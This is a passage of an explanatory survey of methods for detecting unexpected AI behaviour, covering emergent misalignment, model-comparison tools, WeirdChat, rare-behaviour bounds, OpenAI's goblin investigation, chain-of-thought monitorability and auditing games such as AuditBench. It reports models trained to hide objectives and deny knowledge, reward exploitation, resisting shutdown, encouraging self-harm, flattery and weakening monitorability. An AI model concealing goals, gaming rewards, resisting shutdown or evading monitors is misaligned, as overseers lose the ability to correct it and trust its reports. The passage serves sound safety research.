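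OpenAI found that further training can reverse the effect, but a good test result afterwards may be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and retrained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. It then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When they added an instruction about coding to the prompt, it occasionally gave misaligned answers to two of the eight test questions. Even a test written specifically for emergent misalignment can miss it, because the behaviour may now appear only when the prompt resembles the original training data.

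Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model learns many characters during early training, and harmful examples strengthen a malicious one. In support of this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data and present before the harmful training began. Blocking this pattern during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

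Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the harmful training prompts. After training, the model gave its least malicious answers to the prompts furthest from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73.

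That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the model layer with the best correlation. Their other evidence is stronger. When they rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. The internal patterns associated with misalignment were also very similar for medical and financial advice, but almost unrelated for medical advice and insecure code. Whether researchers find a shared pattern may therefore depend on which datasets they compare.

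If Li and colleagues are right, a developer could predict before training which prompts are most at risk. But the developer would still have to know that the training might make the model malicious, because distance can only be used to predict where a change is likely, not what the change will be.

### Comparing two models without a list of behaviours

Betley's group had an odd self-rating to follow up. Researchers without such a clue can give a model the same prompts before and after an intervention and look for any difference in the answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this.

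The program starts with a large collection of prompts, sorted into groups called contexts. Pope and colleagues used three collections:

- Persona has 1,000 statements for each of 135 traits, such as agreeableness. The prompt asks whether the model would say the statement.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds.
- BOLD has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish.

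Persona's traits already served as contexts. For the other two collections, software grouped similar prompts into contexts, 15 for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD.

Both models then answer the same prompts under matching settings, so differences can't come from one model getting harder or stranger questions. For each context, a language model reads 20 answers from each version and briefly describes how they differ. Pope and colleagues used GPT-5 for this step.

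GPT-5 can find a pattern in any 40 answers, even one that is due to chance, so the program tests each description on prompts that GPT-5 wasn't given. A cheaper judge, Qwen3-Next, gets the description and one new answer but isn't told which version wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.

If the description captures a real difference, the original model's answers should get higher ratings. The program measures this with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed one. A useless description has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. With N ratings split equally between the two versions, the standard error of a useless description's AUC is about

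1 / √(3N)

which is 0.053 for 120 ratings and 0.029 for 400. The program applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across all the descriptions for a collection and discards those that fail. If only one of 135 descriptions reflected a real difference, it would need an AUC of about 0.68 to pass with 120 ratings, or 0.60 with 400. Finally, GPT-5 summarises the themes that recur in the surviving descriptions.

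Using language models to write and check the descriptions costs about nine cents per description. An audit of one intervention produces 200 descriptions, so it costs roughly $18, plus the computing needed to generate the answers.

### Recovering 36 planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested the program on differences they had created. They told one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power. They did this four times for each of 36 personas and checked whether the program could identify the persona from prompts about the other 35.

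In one example, the two copies responded to the statement that attraction to people of the same gender is natural. The ordinary copy answered as a neutral AI and referred to current science, while the other wrote about the Vedas and dharma. GPT-5's description mentioned the Hindu point of view, and an AI judge accepted the description as a match.

In every run, at least one context revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the contexts did. The average is stronger evidence than the success in every run. If the AI judge wrongly accepted 5% of descriptions, then with 35 chances per run, 83% of runs would have at least one false match (1 − 0.95³⁵), but that error rate can't explain an average of 65%.

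Recovery rates also varied widely around the average. The program recovered the wish to influence the world from 88% of contexts but opposition to LGBTQ rights from only 10%, probably because the model tended to avoid playing that role. However, prompts about LGBTQ rights were among the best at revealing other personas, so a topic can be a useful probe even when the model's views on it haven't changed.

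This was a fairly easy test. Pope and colleagues chose personas that show clearly in free text, and some of the other contexts were closely related to the planted one, such as wanting power and wanting powerful positions. They also planted the personas with an instruction, which affects almost every answer, while real side effects were much fainter. Nearly every context produced a description that passed, with an average AUC of 0.94.

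### Side effects of three interventions

Pope and colleagues then compared models before and after three real interventions. For reasoning distillation, they used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on worked reasoning from its larger model R1. For knowledge editing, they changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B, for example changing Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, Albania. For unlearning, they used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

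| Intervention | Persona (135 tested) | BOLD (50 tested) | TruthfulQA (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

After distillation, the model reasoned step by step and stayed on the subject, as expected. It was also more likely to give answers that opposed harm and favoured honesty and human supervision, although the distillation was meant to teach reasoning. Pope and colleagues suggest that these habits came from R1, which had a lot of training with human feedback. The original Llama often wandered into anecdotes and contradicted itself, so some of the change may come from a rambling model learning to behave like an assistant. Comparing the distilled model with one trained on ordinary assistant answers would help separate these explanations.

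Knowledge editing produced the most surprising results. By the usual measures, the edits mostly worked. The model gave the new answers 98% of the time, and its probability of agreeing with Persona statements changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. Its longer answers changed far more. It turned personality questions into clinical assessments with rating scales, and it digressed into politics in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. When completing sentences about entertainers, it often described them as political figures.

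Pope and colleagues think that the Albanian material spread from edits such as the one about Tirana, and that the rating scales may come from the edits' question format. They also report that the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception, which would be a worrying result of changing ten facts.

The evidence for this moral change is weaker than the number of passing descriptions suggests. A single description may mention clinical language, odd politics and a tolerance for deception, and the judge may recognise the edited model from the clinical language alone. Passing the test shows that the description as a whole helps tell the models apart, but it doesn't confirm every part. The summary of themes has no statistical test of its own. A researcher worried about deception would need to test for it directly.

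The choice of judge also matters when the differences are small. Pope and colleagues repeated the checks with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instead of Qwen. The average number of passing descriptions per collection barely changed for distillation, from 52.7 to 53.3, but fell from 29.3 to 14 for knowledge editing.

The results for unlearning depended heavily on the prompts. No proposed difference passed the test on the personality statements, which suggests that the program doesn't report false differences where there are few to find. But when the model was asked to complete Wikipedia sentences, it left blanks, gave vague answers and assigned people the wrong roles. The effect was mild, with no AUC above 0.644. A team that had used only the personality statements would have concluded that the unlearning had no side effects.

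### Why a comparison can miss emergent misalignment

Even with suitable prompts, a program like this could miss the model trained on insecure code. Suppose 5.9% of the model's answers are clearly malicious, and the judge recognises all of those but rates the rest no better than chance. The AUC would be 0.5 + 0.059/2, or about 0.53. If a description with that AUC were the only one of 135 to pass, it would need roughly 4,400 ratings, and Pope and colleagues used between 80 and 400. There is also a 30% chance (0.941²⁰) that none of the 20 answers GPT-5 reads would be malicious, and then it couldn't describe the malice.

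Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures. Any comparison of two versions of a model will also miss faults that both share, such as the password guessing that Anthropic found in every Claude model it tested. To find a rare or shared fault, researchers usually have to name it and search for prompts that bring it out.

### WeirdChat and the search for prompts

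The research nonprofit Transluce has run such a search on a large scale. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 behaviour patterns and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two versions of Qwen3.6. The team searched the models' responses to single messages for broad kinds of trouble, such as harm to the user, misinformation and false statements about what the model had done.

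Some of the results are just strange. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and a model called Inkling made a sexual advance to someone who had asked how to clean grout. Others are dangerous. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, encouraged a user with high medical bills to end their life. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit also looks for known kinds of behaviour in many settings, but WeirdChat's programs keep searching for the wording that triggers a behaviour.

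Chowdhury and colleagues used two search methods. One had access to the model's inner workings and gradually evolved prompts towards a behaviour. The other generated and tested a very large number of prompts. For both, an AI judge worked through a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions, to decide whether the behaviour had occurred.

A search that tries many prompts will also find mistakes in the rubric. An early rubric for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, so the search could succeed by finding harmless first-aid tips. To fix the rubrics, a person read transcripts from the search and labelled whether each one showed the behaviour. Where the judge's labels differed, a language model rewrote the rubric to match the person's. The team repeated this until the two sets of labels matched consistently.

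This guards against the errors the person happened to see, but a later search may find others. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models under study, so it may have overlooked faults in its own answers. Even a perfect rubric covers only the behaviour it describes. *Toward a public science of model behavior* notes that researchers usually choose a behaviour as a stand-in for some wider tendency or risk. A model that answers one lifeboat question in Russian may or may not have a general problem with languages.

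### What the rates in the catalogue mean

Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into patterns and asked for many new answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some occur in 1% of answers and others almost every time. These figures apply to the prompts that the search selected. How often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use also depends on how often people write such prompts:

overall rate = sum over all prompts of (share of use × rate for that prompt)

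Suppose a model behaves badly in 30% of its answers to one kind of message. The catalogue would list 30% however often people send such messages. But the model would give three bad answers in every 100 million conversations if one conversation in ten million contained such a message, and 30,000 if one in a thousand did.

The number of patterns found in each model isn't a fair way to rank the models either, because it depends on how thoroughly the programs searched each one. The catalogue is useful because each entry shows that a behaviour is possible and includes a prompt other researchers can use to reproduce it.

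### A lower bound on a rare behaviour

Searching for prompts that produce a behaviour is difficult when the behaviour is rare. If one prompt produces it once in 10,000 answers and another once in a million, 100 answers to each will probably contain no examples, so the search program can't rank the two prompts.

Transluce's 2025 method, the propensity bound (PRBO), gets around this by using a second model that shows the behaviour much more readily. 3Blue1Brown's short profile of the lab, *Transluce*, describes the bound as a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a criterion written in plain language. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains that the calculation combines a score for how well the second model's answer fits the criterion with a correction for how likely the original model was to write the same answer.

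The idea is easiest to follow for a behaviour that is either present or absent. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes answer y, and q(y) the probability that the helper does. Suppose the helper always shows the behaviour. The average of p(y)/q(y) over the helper's answers can't exceed the true rate, because it adds up the original model's probabilities for some or all of the answers that show the behaviour. The average of a set of logarithms is also never greater than the logarithm of the average. Therefore

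log(true rate) ≥ average of [log p(y) − log q(y)]

An invented example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose only two bad answers are at all likely, and the original model writes A with probability 0.0006 and B with probability 0.0004, so the true rate is 0.001. If the helper writes each of them half the time, the ratios of the original model's probabilities to the helper's are 0.0012 and 0.0008. The bound is then √(0.0012 × 0.0008), or about 0.00098, which is about 2% below the true rate.

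Now suppose the helper also writes a third bad answer, C, and gives all three equally often. The original model would produce C only once in a billion tries. The bound falls to about 0.00002, although the true rate has hardly changed. So a high bound is good evidence that the behaviour occurs at least that often for the prompt, but a low bound may only mean that the helper imitated the original model poorly.

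Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts that raise the bound. The search can make progress before the original model has ever produced the behaviour, because a better prompt makes the helper's bad answers more likely under the original model. The agents found ordinary-looking messages that led models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 to encourage self-harm.

### Estimating the rate and finding typical examples

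A related technique, importance sampling, estimates the rate itself by averaging the ratios. In the example with two answers, the average of 0.0012 and 0.0008 is 0.001, the true rate. But if the helper wrote A 99% of the time, most small samples would contain only A and give an estimate of about 0.0006.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues made unsafe helper models by altering a model's internal activity. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

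They also showed that testing one answer per question can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for similar prompts.

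A helper model may also produce untypical examples. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) generated 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which gave true examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. It then tested whether methods that use less compute produced a similar range of examples. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the results differed greatly from what the model writes without that instruction. Training it on true examples worked better, but needed about a million calls to the model to overtake the low-compute methods. No method tested was both efficient and able to reproduce the true range of examples.

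These were simple behaviours, such as swearing, in answers of at most 50 tokens, and Xun and colleagues expect harder cases to be worse. A developer who trained a model to avoid the examples a search found might therefore leave the more typical forms of the behaviour unchanged.

### How to score surprise

Programs can search for unexpected behaviour more systematically if they can measure how unexpected it is. WeirdChat has an AI judge rank its entries by how surprising or dangerous they are, so its ranking doesn't measure surprise alone. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, count a side effect as surprising if language models fail to predict it. They show these models, which they call auditors, some training data and ask what side effects training on it would have.

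They score the predictions in two ways. In the open-ended version, one auditor lists four possible side effects, and a judge rates how closely each matches the real one. Surprise is one minus the highest rating, so if the closest guess scores 0.6, the surprise is 0.4. In the multiple-choice version, three auditors each pick from a list of behaviours that includes the right one, and surprise is the share of auditors who get it wrong. The open-ended version is closer to the problem developers face, since they have no list to choose from, but it depends on a judge's view of what counts as a match.

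Ye and colleagues cite a real case of this problem, in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills that turned out, after the model's release, to have made it less honest. To get many more cases to study, they built programs that search for training data that looks ordinary but causes one of eight chosen behaviours, and whose effect is hard to predict. The behaviours included resisting shutdown and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. The programs tested each dataset of about 150 examples by training a small model on it.

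This produced 6,575 datasets. All three multiple-choice auditors missed the behaviour for 20% of them. One such dataset contained everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

A search for surprising results will also favour flukes, because nobody can predict noise. Ye and colleagues checked the results with a stronger judge, but they used answers from the original training run, so the check couldn't show whether retraining the model would have the same effect. They report that some side effects disappeared on retraining, but 72% of the datasets also changed the behaviour of all five other models they tried. That share was 84% when all the auditors had predicted the side effect and 53% when none had. Some of the most surprising effects were probably accidents of one training run or one model, but many were real.

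How surprising an effect is also depends on who is predicting it. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets. Many datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviours, so naming any one of them counted as correct. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50% for random guessing.

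GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the researchers is partly due to one popular answer, that a dataset made the trained model more likely to resist shutdown. This was true of about two thirds of the datasets, so always giving that answer would have scored slightly better than the researchers did. When only the behaviour that each dataset was built to cause counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 57% and the researchers scored 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. This suggests that developers could use such predictions to decide what to test after training.

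### Looking for anything odd

Researchers who search for anything odd, with no particular behaviour in mind and no second model for comparison, have to rely on their own idea of what is normal. The discovery of emergent misalignment began this way, when a model's rating of itself seemed too low. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a public list that anyone can add to, collects other examples. According to one entry, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. The person who started the list would like to turn it into a reproducible test but hasn't had time.

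A list like this can include things that no developer would think to test, but it has many gaps because it depends on people noticing something, realising that others might care and bothering to report it. If every model has the same habit, users may think it is normal and not report it.

Some habits are also invisible in a single answer. Suppose a model used to mention goblins in one answer out of 10,000 and now does so in one out of 1,000. Someone who reads 50 of the new answers has a 95% chance of seeing no goblins, and a single goblin in a metaphor wouldn't seem odd. But a program that counts how often each word appears in a million answers from each version would find about 1,000 mentions of goblins, up from about 100. Nobody would have to suspect goblins in advance, as long as the developer had kept the full text of the answers.

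## Reading conversation records and the inside of the model

People noticed the models' habit of mentioning goblins, rather than finding it by counting every word. OpenAI had kept the text of the models' answers and used it to work out where the habit came from.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed.

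With GPT-5.4, staff and users saw even more of the creatures, and OpenAI looked again. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality. One of them, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

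This narrowed the search but didn't settle the cause. The playful instructions alone might have produced the creature words, and people who pick a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI checked its records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, or reward, for each answer. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

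Users' interests can't explain that difference, because both answers came from the same task. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would show whether the goblin itself raised the score. OpenAI doesn't report trying this. The result would matter little for the fix, because a reward that favours answers with goblins will produce more goblins either way.

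The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI tracked the words through training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The company also reuses some of a model's answers as examples for later training, which can strengthen a habit that has already spread. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

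OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause. Staff noticed the mentions as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to limit them.

So people raised the alarm all three times. OpenAI could then trace the likely cause by connecting several records: what the model wrote to users, which personality it was using, what it wrote in training, and what reward it got. An average score would have preserved none of this. The evidence that the Nerdy reward was the cause is still partly circumstantial. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without it. Later models won't quite provide that comparison, because OpenAI removed the reward and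 filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time.

### Searching conversations for unhappy users

OpenAI has also looked for failures that nobody has named yet. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which an AI judge searches past ChatGPT conversations for ones where the user becomes more upset, frustrated or discouraged. The judge then considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused the change, and quotes its evidence. AI models group the diagnoses into common themes. OpenAI has run this method on millions of conversations in several languages.

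Some of the failures would have been hard to recognise without the user's reaction. One user asked for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT wrote code that looked reasonable until the user ran it and it deleted entire rows of their data. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help, which would have been harmless if made only once.

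ChatGPT was roughly twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, in conversations where the mood worsened. Reading those conversations is a useful way to find violations, but it can still miss most of them. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of 100,000 conversations, and ChatGPT breaks a rule in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. Researchers would read 5,000 conversations, find at most 100 violations, and miss the 950 in the other 95,000.

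The factor of two may also be a little too high. An angry complaint points the judge to a mistake that it could more easily miss in a cheerful conversation. Judging ChatGPT's answers with the user's replies removed would test for this.

The method is weakest when the user is happy with bad behaviour. Many users liked GPT-4o more after an update made it flatter them, so their mood would have been a poor guide to the problem. Harm to someone outside the conversation is also easy to miss. One user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, and ChatGPT did so. The judge flagged the conversation because it classified the pleas in the message as signs of the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". It would have missed the same request if the message had been calmer.

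Sheahan checked whether the grouped diagnoses matched known differences between models, and they did. The judges found GPT-5 less warm in tone than GPT-4o but also less likely to say untrue things. This is good evidence that the judges respond to real differences, though it can't show how many unknown ones they miss.

More capable judges did better on a separate test with labels from human experts. GPT-5 beat o3, which beat the older o1. That test contained more problems than ordinary traffic does, so a judge's flags would be wrong more often on ordinary traffic. For example, a judge might catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of sound conversations. About 95% of its flags would be right if half the conversations contained a violation, but only about 15% would be right if 1% did, and people would have to sort out the false flags.

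Privacy also limits the search. OpenAI included only conversations from users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may use ChatGPT for different things, such as confidential work, and the search misses any failures in their conversations. To protect users, Sheahan also paraphrased the published examples and removed direct quotations, so outsiders can't check the judges' diagnoses. WeirdChat could publish its transcripts because programs had written the prompts.

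### What written reasoning leaves out

Many transcripts contain a chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. It can explain behaviour that the answer alone doesn't, as it did when Mythos 5.1 scored badly on an honesty test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says reading this text can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and final outputs. But the company worried that changes in training could make the chain of thought less informative.

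*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a later OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), supports the worry. They measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well models can control what their reasoning contains. A model that can solve problems without written reasoning may leave out steps a reader needs. If it can also control its reasoning, it may write steps that look innocent.

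Wang, Low and colleagues found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/6, the perplexity falls to 6. The first stage of training aims only to predict text, so improving that stage lowers perplexity. The usual way to build a stronger model therefore also makes its written reasoning a less complete record.

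Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control over the reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out.

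draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and urges all leading laboratories to publish their own figures. A correlation across released models can't establish the cause by itself, because a newer model usually differs from an older one in many ways besides its perplexity.

Researchers can fall back on recording what an agent does, not just what it writes about its plans. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews both the actions and the reasoning text of another. But this kind of monitoring may be getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests of models before release, many of the properties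 that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Turning internal activity into readable features

A model that leaves something out of its text must still compute it somewhere. Its internal activity is a list of numbers, but most of them mean little individually because each one helps represent many different concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that translates the list into features a person can try to interpret. If x is the list, the autoencoder first computes a much longer list f, and then uses f to rebuild the original:

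f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

W, V, b and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Each entry in f is the strength of one feature, and the maximum turns negative values into zeros. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

The distance term rewards an accurate copy. The sum penalises using many features at once, so the autoencoder learns to describe each moment with a few features and leave the rest at zero. Increasing λ makes the descriptions shorter but the copies less accurate.

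Researchers name each feature afterward. They read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model describe those passages, and choose a label such as "legal language". The label is an interpretation, like the name of a factor in factor analysis, and it can be wrong.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features can expose what a model refuses to say. They trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. One version always answered as if the user were a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret with help from different tools.

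Thousands of features can be active in a conversation, so the researchers ranked them by

score = average activation × log(1 / how often the feature is active in general)

Suppose one feature has an average activation of 5 but is active on half of all text, while another averages 1 and is active on one token in 1,000. Their scores are about 3.5 and 6.9. The rare feature ranks higher even though its activation is weaker, because a feature that is active half the time does little to distinguish this conversation from others.

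Cywiński and colleagues also used the logit lens, which takes the activity from a middle layer of the model, applies the model's last step to it, and lists the words the activity points to. Both tools consistently helped the guesser. But the best method, called prefilling, needed only text. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue.

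### Comparing two models from the inside

Researchers studying an intervention have a simpler option because they have the model from before the change. They can run the same text through both versions and subtract one version's internal activations from the other's at every token. This cancels out the activity the versions share, so the difference, averaged over many texts, mostly reflects the new training. Researchers can then use the logit lens to turn that difference into words.

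The best evidence for looking inside the model comes from Minder and colleagues (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this study, an AI agent that compared the model's internal activity before and after further training identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

This result may be partly a product of the test, however. Minder and colleagues also found that training on a narrow subject changes a small, easily readable part of the model's activity. A company that trains on a broad mixture of data might leave fainter traces. Cywiński and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to their two smallest datasets.

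Researchers can also subtract the parameters themselves. The difference between two tables of parameters can be written as a sum of simple patterns, from the largest to the smallest:

W(after) − W(before) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the size of a pattern, and u and v give its direction. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the largest pattern. It reports that the behaviour that researchers had implanted was concentrated in that pattern, whereas earlier comparisons had failed to isolate the unusual behaviour an auditor wants to find.

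The same work describes a method that amplifies the difference between the two versions' next-token probabilities, without examining the model's internals. If training raised a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.02, the logarithm of the ratio is 3.0. For a common word that went from 0.30 to 0.33, it is about 0.1. Text generated by favoring words with large differences will tend to drift towards whatever the training added.

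All these comparisons are blind to faults that both versions share, as any comparison of outputs is.

### A game with a hidden objective

To test whether a tool can uncover a model's secrets, researchers need a model whose secret they already know. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the objective of earning high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the objective.

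That result was encouraging, but it came from only four teams, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic researchers had AI agents play instead. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

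If the attempts had failed independently, four of them would have had a 43% chance of including a correct answer (1 − 0.87⁴), and ten would have had a 75% chance. Many copies were running, so a rate of 42% suggests either that they tended to make the same mistakes or that some found the correct answer but it wasn't selected.

Anthropic has published the complete log of a 781-turn auditing session in which Claude investigated a model. By turn 30, Claude suspected that the reward had taught the model a commercial bias. At turn 126, it searched the training data, found a fictional Oxford study about biases in AI training, and revised its diagnosis. By turn 779, it was 95% confident that coordinated fabrications in many fields had corrupted the model, a much broader diagnosis. It listed 139 behaviours, from promoting bottled water to giving several examples when one was enough.

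A pass or fail result couldn't show how Claude reached its diagnosis, or how weak some of its reasoning was. An instruction could suppress the behaviours, and Claude took this as proof of where they came from, but an instruction can suppress a habit whatever its source. The log also shows that the first big clue came from searching the training data. None of the tools in the session read the model's internal activity. Success in a game like this therefore isn't enough to show that interpretability tools work, because investigators may have found the answer some other way.

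### AuditBench

AuditBench compares the tools one at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything that Anthropic researchers do. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. Before this last step, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts. The stronger method cut that to about 2%.

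The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each session it made ten guesses, and an AI judge decided whether any of them was right. Having ten guesses makes success easier, since a list of common faults will sometimes include the right one, but the investigator got ten with every tool. The table shows success rates over 896 sessions per tool, 16 for each model investigated.

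| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user messages or prefilling, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
| User messages, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues ordinary text instead of answering as a chatbot. The "user messages" tool has the model write the user's next message. In the many-prompt versions, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and returned all the results.

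Five tools worked on the models' internal activity. On the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group. Steering towards honesty did harm because it made models confess to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then wasted time on.

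One case does support the claim that sparse autoencoders catch what behaviour tests miss. An investigator that could only chat with a model discovered its bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 sessions. With a list of active features, some of which concerned regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But prefilling and text completion with many prompts each succeeded in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model while adjusting their tools, so all these figures may be somewhat too high.

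The model that praised Anthropic researchers is a counterexample, because none of the internal tools helped. Most of them read the model's activity on the same 50 general prompts, where a behaviour that depends on who the user is may have barely shown up. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the imaginary users often said that they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 sessions for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another.

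Internal tools sometimes catch what ordinary chat misses, but in AuditBench the best text-based tools caught more, and Cywiński and colleagues found the same. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which investigators with access only to a model's text couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming. AuditBench also used one base model, narrow training and a small investigator, so its ranking of tools may not hold for a stronger investigator or for a fault that emerged by accident.

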